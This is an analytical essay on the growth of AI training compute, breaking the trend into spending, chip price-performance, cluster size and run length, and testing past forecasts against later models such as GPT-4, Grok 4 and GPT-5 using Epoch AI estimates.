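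Cost forecasts depend heavily on the growth rate chosen. If costs grow 2.4x a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, they reach about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027, while at 3.5x a year they reach $4.7 billion. For July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, the two rates give about $300 million and $730 million.

Spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute on any of these figures. Its share is 61% if cost grows 2.4x a year and compute grows 4.2x, 78% if they grow 3.5x and 5x, and 75% between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth among notable models since 2010 to spending. Companies' total compute budgets, which cover much more than final training runs, have been growing about as fast, at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

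### Is the growth rate a law of technology?

A growth rate can be descriptive, meaning it summarises what happened over some period, or structural, meaning it would stay the same if the surrounding conditions changed. The half-life of a radioactive material is structural for most purposes, because it doesn't depend on who owns the material or what they paid for it. The average growth rate of a city's population is descriptive, since a new factory or a housing shortage would change it.

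The split by cost suggests that g mostly reflects rising spending rather than a 5x annual advance in computing technology, although straight lines on charts of training compute can make g look structural. If spending had stayed constant while FLOP per dollar grew as the 5x and 3.5x figures imply, training compute would have grown only 1.43x a year. It would have doubled every 23 months, about as fast as OpenAI found for the decades before 2012.

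Moore's law describes only a small part of the growth. Chip speed has grown 1.41x a year since 2018, which matches the Moore's law pace of doubling every two years. In the hardware split, this accounts for 27% of the growth, or 21% if the total is 5x a year. If training compute had grown from GPT-3's level at 1.41x a year, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Grok 4 used about 280 times as much.

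Moore's law also depended on chipmakers continuing to invest, but once they had made a better chip, every buyer could benefit without spending more. Growth from larger clusters requires someone to buy more chips each time. Growth from longer training runs is limited too, and Epoch AI puts the economic limit at around nine months per run. If run length kept growing 1.53x a year, a 30-day run would become one of almost six years after a decade.

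The split is an accounting identity, true of any training run whatever caused the change, so it isn't enough to predict what would happen if spending stopped growing. The parts can influence one another. High demand for AI chips gives manufacturers more money to develop better ones, so flat budgets might also slow growth in FLOP per dollar. Cheaper computing could in turn encourage developers to spend more. The figure of 1.43x a year comes from holding one part constant, and the actual result could be higher or lower.

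The best argument for treating g as more than a description is that developers may compensate when one part of it slows down. A company that wants its next model to use a certain amount of compute can use more chips or train for longer. Epoch AI notes that if training runs stop getting longer, developers could expand their clusters faster. If developers always compensated, total compute growth would be more predictable than the growth of its parts.

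But g would then depend on how much companies want larger models and how much they can pay. A fall in revenue or a loss of investor confidence could change g even if chip technology kept improving at the same pace. Epoch AI treats its estimates as descriptive and recommends 4x to 5x a year as a starting point for expectations, to be adjusted for bottlenecks or reasons to expect faster growth.

### How a steady total can hide changing parts

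g stays constant as long as the growth rates of its parts add up to the same total. One rate can fall while another rises by the same amount, and a log-scale chart of total compute will still show a straight line.

The formula for the variance of a sum shows when the total will be steadier than its parts. For two growth rates a and b,

Var(a + b) = Var(a) + Var(b) + 2 Cov(a, b)

If the two vary independently, the covariance is zero and the sum varies more than either part. The sum can vary less than both only if the covariance is negative, meaning that one tends to be low when the other is high. This would happen if developers trained for longer when they used fewer chips.

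Epoch AI's hardware split offers a hint of trade-offs among its three factors. If the errors in the three slopes were independent, the top of the range for their product would be about 1.40 times the bottom. For the direct fit to training compute, the ratio is only 1.24, slightly less than the 1.27 for the number of chips alone. This isn't strong evidence, because the direct fit probably also has a narrower range due to more models having a known value for training compute.

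Chip prices since 2023 show that the same growth in training compute can come from different mixes of spending and price-performance. If training compute had grown exactly 5x a year and FLOP per dollar had followed Epoch AI's price-performance series, spending on the largest runs would have had to grow 4.7x a year until mid-2024, while price-performance was growing only 6% a year. Once price-performance was doubling each year, spending would have had to grow only 2.5x a year. Growth in the first period would have depended almost entirely on higher spending, but this difference would not be visible in total compute alone.

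If training runs stopped getting longer, developers could have to buy more hardware even if g and the growth in cost per run stayed the same. If the cost of a run grows 3.5x a year and training time grows 1.4x, the value of the cluster grows 2.5x. If training time then stops growing, the value of the cluster must grow 3.5x a year to keep compute growing at 5x. After three years, the developer would need a cluster worth 2.7 times as much as if runs had kept getting longer.

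Extrapolating each part of the growth rate separately shows what continued growth would require. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) does this for the largest clusters. It projects that, if past trends continue, the leading cluster in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power.

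## Final training runs and other quantities called compute

In the exponential model, C(t) is the number of operations in one AI model's final training run. "Compute" can also mean everything a company runs during research, all the chips a company uses, the largest data centre, or every AI chip in the world. These quantities grow at different rates, so a forecaster who uses one quantity's growth rate to predict another can be badly wrong within a few years.

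These quantities also differ greatly in size. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025, on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for three to five and a half months. At the end of 2024, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s in total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The largest data centre, Colossus 1, held about 100,000, and chipmakers had sold the equivalent of almost 7 million.

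An H100-equivalent is a unit of speed. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

### Stocks, flows and dollars

Some of these quantities are stocks, measured at one time, such as the chips in a data centre. Others are flows, added or used over a period, such as the chips sold in a quarter. Compute spending is a flow of dollars, and a dollar buys more computing each year. Training compute is the total amount of computing used in one training run.

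All the estimates in the table come from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Type | Annual factor | Doubling time | Period | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language model training runs | FLOP per run | 5x | 5.2 months | Since 2020 | Nov 2026 |
| Chips sold each quarter | Flow | about 6x | 4.6 months | 2023 | Oct 2026 |
| Chips sold each quarter | Flow | 2.5x | 9 months | Since 2024 | Oct 2026 |
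| "Available capacity", fitted to quarterly sales | Flow | 3.3x | 7 months | Since 2022 | Jan 2026 |
| Largest data centre, by computing speed | Stock | 3.3x | 7 months | Since Aug 2024 | June 2026 |
| Largest data centre, by power capacity | Stock | 2.3x | 10 months | Since mid-2024 | Sept 2026 |
| Chips used by OpenAI | Stock | about 4x | 6 months | 2023 to 2025 | Sept 2026 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | Dollars | 4x | 6 months | 2023 to Q3 2026 | Nov 2026 |
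| OpenAI's compute spending | Dollars | 3x | 7.6 months | To 2026 | Nov 2026 |

Epoch AI presented its January figure of 3.3x as growth in the total stock of available capacity, but fitted the line to the chips sold each quarter. The October figure of 2.5x also describes quarterly sales. It is lower mainly because the earlier fit included 2023, when sales surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the difference isn't evidence that growth suddenly slowed during 2026. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

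Gaps in the data may also have raised the January figure. Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 for NVIDIA and Google but only in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. In the first quarter of 2024, those three companies supplied about a quarter of the new capacity in its table. If they had supplied the same share all along, the fitted rate would be about 2.9x instead of 3.3x. Epoch AI thinks the effect is minimal because it believes the three companies sold less in earlier years.

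If sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, the installed total grows at the same rate. After a surge, the total is small compared with current sales, so it grows faster than sales do. Epoch AI's estimates add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2023, 6.9 million by 2024 and 20 million by 2025. The total grew 4.4x in 2024 and 2.9x in 2025. If sales grow 2.5x a year after 2025, the total will grow about 2.6x in 2026, and its annual growth will then approach 2.5x. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year.

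Chips take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. A constant delay barely affects the growth rate, but it changes any company's estimated share of the total.

### The largest site and the largest companies

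The growth rate for the largest data centre comes from a line fitted to only ten record-holding observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and opening dates to reflect its uncertainty, 90% of the fitted growth rates fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), until the second half of 2027. Two larger sites should then return the record to the trend by early 2028.

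Computing speed has grown faster than power capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for power capacity. With speed doubling every seven months, speed per watt of capacity rose about 1.4x a year. Using power as a stand-in for compute would miss that gain.

Training compute can grow 5x a year while cluster speed grows only about 3.6x, because runs are getting longer. The largest data centre has grown at a similar rate, 3.3x a year, so the biggest sites seem to have roughly kept up with the clusters used for the biggest runs. The comparison is loose because a data centre can serve several customers or run many jobs at once. SpaceXAI, for example, now rents all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Developers can also link several sites for one run, although Epoch AI has seen this only at sizes below the frontier.

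Inference, which means running finished models for customers, is the main complication at the company level because it uses many of AI developers' chips. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, so research took about 74% of the total. In 2025 it took about half. The growth factor for OpenAI's total compute that year was therefore about 1.5 times the growth factor for its research compute.

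Spending also grows more slowly than the number of H100-equivalents it pays for. OpenAI's spending has grown 3x a year, while its chip capacity grew about 4x a year, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its spending grew 4x a year, and its capacity should have grown faster than that unless it paid more for each unit of computing.

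How much compute a company is counted as using depends partly on accounting. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for this computing and counts all the revenue as its own, whereas until 2026 OpenAI counted 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the chips. Including the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%. That would change the total's growth rate only if the percentage changed over time.

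### The final run's share of research compute

Before the final run, developers use compute to test designs at small scale, generate training data and train models that they never release. If R is total research and development compute and s is the share used for final runs, then final-run compute is s × R, and its growth rate is again the sum of the growth rates of s and R.

Suppose total research compute grows 4x a year while the final run's share of it halves over two years. Research compute is then 16 times larger, but the final run is only 8 times larger, so it grew 2.8x a year. If the share had doubled instead, the final run would have grown 5.7x a year. The same growth in research compute can therefore produce very different trends in published training compute.

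Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated this share for three companies:

| Company | Research and development compute | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion (2024) | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million (July 2024 to June 2025) | 12.3% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, start from the spending they disclosed when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu compared it with the cost of training models released one quarter later, because companies do most of the work on a model before its release. They converted each model's training compute into dollars with

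cost = training compute / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Running 10²⁴ FLOP on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, would cost about $2.2 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

The estimates are rough. Denain and Wu allowed prices from $1.50 to $3 an hour and utilisation from 15% to 35% for most training. One of MiniMax's video models, Hailuo 02, might have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a low estimate, because it removes those models' final runs from the numerator but leaves the research behind them in the denominator.

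The share of OpenAI's 2024 spending on training and research compute that went to final runs depends on how many years OpenAI spread the research cost over. Documents for investors listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the $1 billion being one year's portion of the research cost. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which makes it $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If OpenAI spread it over four years, the total would be $7 billion and final runs would account for about 7%. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the roughly $500 million spent on final runs. The geometric midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for its cluster size, training duration and compute price imply that it cost about $390 million.

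All three figures are shares of spending, and the final run's share of FLOP is probably higher. Research gets less work out of each chip because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between experiments. If a final run took 10% of spending at 35% utilisation and everything else ran at 20%, it would account for 16% of the FLOP.

Final runs can be a small part of the total at companies of very different sizes, as these three examples show. Companies behind the frontier might have higher shares, because they can copy methods that already work and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question. Nobody has a comparable series over many years, so it is unknown whether the share is rising or falling.

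Final training runs' share of research compute can't exceed 100%, but the two can grow at different rates for years. If final runs grew 5x a year and research compute grew 4x, a share that started at 10% would take about ten years to reach 100%.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that the final training run for GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's research and development spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

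A copy of Epoch AI's data on the website *Power & grid demand* gives about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, a sixfold fall in half a year. At 5x a year, compute would have risen 2.2-fold over that time, so the GPT-5 figure is about one-fourteenth of what the trend would predict from GPT-4.5. Neither figure comes from OpenAI, and both could be well off.

The main reason was a change in post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers shape how a model behaves. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as maths problems with checkable answers, and training adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

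Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September of that year, new reinforcement learning methods produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer could replace $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough, based on limited data, and varies by benchmark.

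OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long, because reinforcement learning needs many experiments and specially designed tasks, and both are slower and more expensive with a large model. Competitors were also pressing OpenAI, especially in coding. A smaller model would be cheaper to serve to customers, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

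A shortage of chips was also a reason not to train GPT-5 with much more compute. Each of OpenAI's earlier main GPT models had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that continuing this pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that such a run would need at least 200,000 GPUs and that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. The run would probably have occupied about half of them for three months, leaving too few for experiments and customers.

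The estimate is plausible. At 35% utilisation, a three-month run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 370,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many in 8-bit. Josh You didn't expect a pre-training run of this size before 2027.

### Did reinforcement learning break the trend or the measure?

Until GPT-5, OpenAI made each main GPT model much larger than the last. The largest training runs were still growing, and Grok 4 had set a new record a month before GPT-5 came out. On the copied figures, GPT-5 ranked fourth at release, so it is among the top five language models that the 5x estimate describes, and it flattens the recent end of the fitted trend.

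During this episode, the trend in the largest training runs was also a poor guide to how much compute the best available models had used. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Growth of 5x a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over the same period.

Developers could get early gains from reinforcement learning with little extra compute because the stage used so little to begin with. Tripling a stage that takes 1% of a run adds only 2% to the total. Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers were increasing compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If pre-training stayed constant and reinforcement learning started at 1% of it, the total would rise only 9% in the first four months, but it would double by eight months and be 11 times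 its original size after a year. Training compute would grow slowly at first and then far faster than 5x a year, until the developer ran short of chips.

Epoch AI therefore doubted that reinforcement learning could keep growing so fast for much more than a year, and expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which led Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores in September 2026. That lead doesn't show that the model used more compute than GPT-4.5, because GPT-5 had outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less.

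Reinforcement learning has complicated the measurement of training compute more than it has changed the trend. Final-run compute clearly includes post-training by definition, but the usual shortcuts for calculating it don't work for reinforcement learning. The formula of six FLOP per parameter per token covers training on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate its attempts, which takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. If it generates four tokens for every one it trains on, the total is about 14 FLOP per parameter for each training token, more than twice what the formula gives.

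Reinforcement learning creates a different problem for the hardware method, because it involves generating text, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu therefore assume lower utilisation for it, 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If half of a run's chip-time moved from 25% utilisation to 10%, its training compute would fall by 30%, even though it used the same chips for the same time and at the same cost.

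A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Including it would count the same run again for every model trained on its output, while excluding it makes the smaller model appear to need less compute than it would have needed without the larger one. If developers used more of this data, measured growth under the narrow definition would fall even if their total effort kept rising at the same rate.

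### When the largest run outgrows the supply of chips

The largest training run is part of the world's computing, so it can't grow faster than the whole for ever. The share of installed compute that a run occupies depends on the speed of its cluster, which is its training compute divided by training time and utilisation. If utilisation is constant,

annual growth in share = growth in training compute / (growth in training time × growth in installed compute)

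With the compute used in training runs growing 5x a year, training time 1.4x and chip supply 2.5x, the largest run's share of chips grows by 5 / (1.4 × 2.5), or about 1.4x a year. At that rate, the share doubles roughly every two years.

Chipmakers had sold about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by March 2024. If these took three months to install, GPT-4.5's cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s was roughly 1.6% to 4% of the installed total in mid-2024. A 2.5% share growing 1.4x a year would reach 25% around the end of 2030.

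Small changes in the rates make a large difference:

| Training compute | Training time | Chip supply | Growth in share | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 1.4x | 2.5x | 1.43x | 6.5 years |
| 5x | constant | 2.5x | 2.0x | 3.3 years |
| 4x | 1.4x | 2.5x | 1.14x | 17 years |
| 6x | 1.4x | 2.5x | 1.71x | 4.3 years |
| 5x | 1.4x | 3.3x | 1.08x | 29 years |

The calculation assumes that all three rates and utilisation stay constant. It ignores retired chips. It also applies the growth rate of quarterly sales to installed compute, which is reasonable once the effect of the 2023 surge has faded. A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training would roughly halve the number of chips a run needs, but only once.

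Longer runs slow the growth in the share of chips that the largest run uses at any moment, but they don't reduce the total work. Its share of all the chip-time available in a year would still grow by the full 5 / 2.5, or 2x a year. A developer that trains for longer also has to wait longer to use those chips for customers and other research.

A company would run out of its own chips before a single training run used most of the world's supply. OpenAI's capacity grew from 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents during 2024, so the middle estimate for GPT-4.5's cluster was about a third of OpenAI's mid-year capacity. If that capacity keeps growing 4x a year, while compute per run grows 5x and training time grows 1.4x, each year's run will need a slightly smaller share of OpenAI's chips. If capacity grew only 2.5x a year, in line with chip supply, runs that started at a third of OpenAI's chips would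 need all of them in about three years.

OpenAI and Anthropic can avoid that limit for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15% to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. It illustrates how a combined share of 20% would grow to about 80% in five years if their compute grew 4x a year and the world's grew 3x. If the world's grew only 2.5x a year, they would reach 80% in about three years. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the total supply.

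## Whether past growth justifies extending the line

Extending the fitted line into the future assumes that past growth rates predict the training compute of later models, that the causes of past growth will persist, and that forecasters know how large their error is likely to be. Each assumption needs its own test, because a rate could predict the compute of new models well for a decade and still depend on something that is about to run out.

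### Old forecasts and later models

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time has been tested over the longest period. GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, one of the last systems in OpenAI's data. If the trend had continued, the compute of the largest training run would have risen nearly 600-fold in that time. Sevilla and colleagues report Lyzhov's finding that it rose 1.5-fold, so extending the line overestimated compute by a factor of about 400.

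Much of this failure came from OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, which was about 200 times Epoch AI's current estimate. On Epoch AI's current list, a Google translation system held the compute record in October 2017, and GPT-3 used about 48 times as much compute as that system. Extending the 3.4-month doubling time from that system would overestimate GPT-3's compute by a factor of 12 instead of 400.

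Correcting AlphaGo Zero's compute figure would also have lowered the growth rate. In an evenly spaced list of 15 models growing 11.5x a year, reducing the last model's compute to 1/200 of its value lowers the fitted rate to about 8x. The forecast would still have been too high, but the error in the starting point contributed more to the overestimate than the error in the rate.

Epoch AI got a much better result in 2024 when it projected from GPT-3 at its own rate of 4x to 5x a year. The table adds projections at the two rates Epoch found using only data up to June 2020.

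| Growth from GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2x a year (notable models to June 2020) | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 4x a year | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5x a year | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.9x a year (frontier models to June 2020) | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

The middle two rates fit well, but Epoch AI chose them using data that already included GPT-4 and Gemini. A forecaster in June 2020 could only have used the other two. Epoch AI describes the projections from those rates as reasonably consistent with what happened, and the true values lie between them. But the higher projection for Gemini is about fifteen times the lower one, and neither rate gave a close estimate by itself.

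The published growth-rate intervals would have misled this forecaster. The 90% interval for notable models, 2.7x to 3.8x a year, implies at most 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. The interval for frontier models, 5.9x to 8.0x a year, implies at least 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4's compute fell between these limits, and Gemini's fell between the corresponding limits for that model. The misses for GPT-4 are only about twofold and could come from errors in its compute estimate. Gemini used less than a third of the minimum implied by the frontier interval.

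Starting from GPT-3 also helped the forecast, because that model had just raised the compute record 36-fold in eight months. A forecaster who started from the record in early September 2019 and assumed growth of 5x a year would have expected about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in March 2023, an eighth of GPT-4's compute.

Models released after Epoch AI published its growth rate of 4x to 5x per year in 2024 provide a better test. At that rate, the largest training run would have grown from Gemini 1.0 Ultra's compute to between 4.5 and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4 came out that month, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is the best evidence that a fitted rate can predict the training compute of later models, although it is one success over 19 months.

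Six months earlier, in January 2025, the same forecast would have looked too high. Gemini was still the largest known model, and its training compute was between a sixth and a quarter of the forecast. xAI then released Grok 3, which closed the gap with a single training run.

### The check for December 2026

If training compute grows 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3, the largest training run in December 2026 would use roughly 3 × 10²⁷ to 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Starting from Grok 4 narrows the range to about 4 to 5 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is between a sixth and a twentieth of the projection from GPT-3. If no larger run has taken place, growth since GPT-3 has averaged about 3.1x a year.

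Either growth has slowed, or developers have trained larger models without publishing enough for outsiders to estimate their size. The second explanation is plausible because estimates for closed models were already poor in 2025. Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It gave no figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and labelled only nine of its estimates high-precision.

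Two of those nine were for Grok 2 and Grok 3, because xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, had said a lot about their hardware. xAI may be overrepresented in the list of record-holders partly because outsiders know more about its training runs.

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of many other closed models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For GPT-4.5, the list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while another copy of Epoch AI's data gives about 4 × 10²⁶, roughly six times as much. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, since their scores also depend on how much computation they use to answer. Most leading models since 2025 are reasoning models, so the data now has a larger gap when developers don't disclose training compute.

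By early 2026, the hardware existed for a training run two to five times larger than Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre at the end of 2025, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of 470,000 H100s. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so using the whole site for three months at 35% utilisation would give about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or half that in 16-bit arithmetic.

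According to the same estimates, Colossus 2 had the computing power of 1.1 million H100s by July. In three months, it could have done 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 6 × 10²⁷ in 8-bit, enough to reach the lower part of the projected range. Reaching 10²⁸ would have taken the entire site about five months in 8-bit. These calculations cover only what the machines could do, and developers also needed the machines for customers and experiments.

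There are also good reasons to think growth slowed. OpenAI had already used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's Josh You expected no pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. Transformer doubted suggestions that xAI might already have completed one. He considered it unrealistic for capacity to grow tenfold a year, as a hundredfold larger model every two years would require. He thought a hundredfold increase every three years, or 4.6x a year, was feasible but ambitious.

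The known record has also stalled before. It didn't rise for 14 months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and it rose by only a third in the three years to September 2019. A 17-month gap after Grok 4 therefore wouldn't show that growth had slowed, even if every developer published its figures. Epoch AI's current estimate of 5x a year since 2020 can't show whether growth has slowed recently either. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the estimate rests mainly on older models. The forecast held in July 2025, but nobody outside the companies can yet say whether it still does.

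### The limit on training time

A fitted line doesn't show why compute grew. People raised this problem soon after OpenAI published its 2018 analysis. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post, recounts Ryan Carey's point that compute available per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in the largest projects. Most of the growth therefore came from companies spending more. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel objected to taking the trend as a reason to expect very capable AI sooner, and argued that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion.

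In 2022, Lohn and Musser extrapolated training costs by assuming that compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Lohn and Musser concluded that this growth was unsustainable because of cost, hardware availability and engineering difficulties, and that it might already be slowing. They were right that the pace couldn't last, but compute for the largest language models continued to grow about 5x a year. We can know that a trend must end without knowing when, so a forecast also needs to estimate when each possible limit would take effect.

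Training time has the clearest one, because Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months. A developer who starts later can use better chips and better training methods. Suppose the developer wants to finish on a given date and commits to its chips and methods at the start of the run. If the run lasts d years, the result is proportional to

d × e^(−rd)

where r is the combined growth rate of chip price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. The quantity being maximised is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Longer runs increase the first factor, while their older chips and methods reduce the second. The product is highest when d = 1/r.

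Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and price-performance 1.35x, which makes r equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length for a training run is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the speed of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms improve 2x a year, the formula gives 12 months, and if they improve 6x, it gives under six.

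The limit is soft. Under the same formula, a 13-month run would still achieve 91% of the maximum effective compute, and a 17-month run 74%. Developers might accept that loss if they had no other way to use more compute. They can also avoid some of it by adding new chips partway through a run, which Epoch AI believes is possible with enough engineering effort. But a company with competitors wouldn't want a run that takes 50% longer and gives a slightly worse result.

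Training runs are getting 1.4x longer each year and at that rate will reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If they then stop getting longer and everything else continues, training compute would grow about 3.6x a year instead of 5x. It would double every 6.5 months instead of every 5.2, and after five years it would be about one-fifth of what 5x annual growth would have produced.

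Developers could use more chips instead of longer training runs, either by building clusters faster or by training across several of them. Growth in training compute would then depend entirely on money, chips and power. Cluster speed would have to grow 5x a year instead of 3.6x. The largest data centre has been growing only 3.3x a year, so a single site would fall further behind each year.

### Money and chip supply

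Grok 4 cost $500 million to train. If training costs grow from there at 3.5x a year, the rate Epoch AI currently reports, the largest run will cost about $260 billion in mid-2030. At the older estimate of 2.4x a year, it would cost $40 billion. The $40 billion figure is easier to believe, but at that rate of spending growth, with price-performance improving 1.49x a year, compute would grow only 3.6x a year.

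According to Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year to keep those companies' compute growing 4x a year, even allowing for better chips. Capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and was using up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits.

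Extending the line soon requires implausible spending. If training compute keeps growing 4x a year while price-performance improves 1.49x a year, spending must grow 2.7x a year. Starting from Epoch AI's illustrative figure of $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach about $20 trillion in 2030, close to a fifth of the world's current output. Capital spending by the large cloud companies has been growing about 1.7x a year.

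Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. That possibility is hard to dismiss entirely, because demand has grown very quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, though Epoch AI says this pace is almost certainly unsustainable. But many people forecast compute in order to predict how much AI will affect the economy, and a forecast based on the assumption of a huge economic effect isn't independent evidence for one.

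If capital spending stayed flat and price-performance kept improving 1.49x a year, each year's new chips would provide 1.49 times as much computing as the previous year's. Compute would keep rising, but its growth rate would fall a long way, towards 1.5x a year. Epoch AI also points out that companies can keep training new models with a fixed amount of compute.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the growth in spending so far to a feedback loop in which investment paid for better clusters, which produced more capable AI, which attracted users and further investment. This loop is a reason to expect growth to continue for a while, and it explains how a trend based on spending could look so regular. It could also work in reverse if users stopped paying enough for better models.

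### Power, sites and construction

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading cluster will need 9 gigawatts of power in June 2030. The projection starts from the 300 megawatts of xAI's Colossus cluster in March 2025 and doubles that figure every year. The projected hardware cost of $200 billion excludes buildings and power equipment, which would add about $90 billion.

Chips are unlikely to be the main obstacle. The paper estimates that between 7.4 million and 144 million chips will be produced in 2030, so the cluster's two million would be between 1% and 27% of that year's output. The lower estimate assumes production grows 1.3x a year from 2 million chips, and the higher one assumes 2x a year from 4.5 million. The paper also considers the cost achievable, citing the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners planned to spend on Stargate over four years.

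Power looks harder, because nine gigawatts is about the output of nine nuclear reactors and no existing industrial facility uses that much. The paper predicts problems with permits, equipment supply and local opposition. It describes a 2-gigawatt cluster in 2028 as likely to be feasible and names power as the probable main constraint after that.

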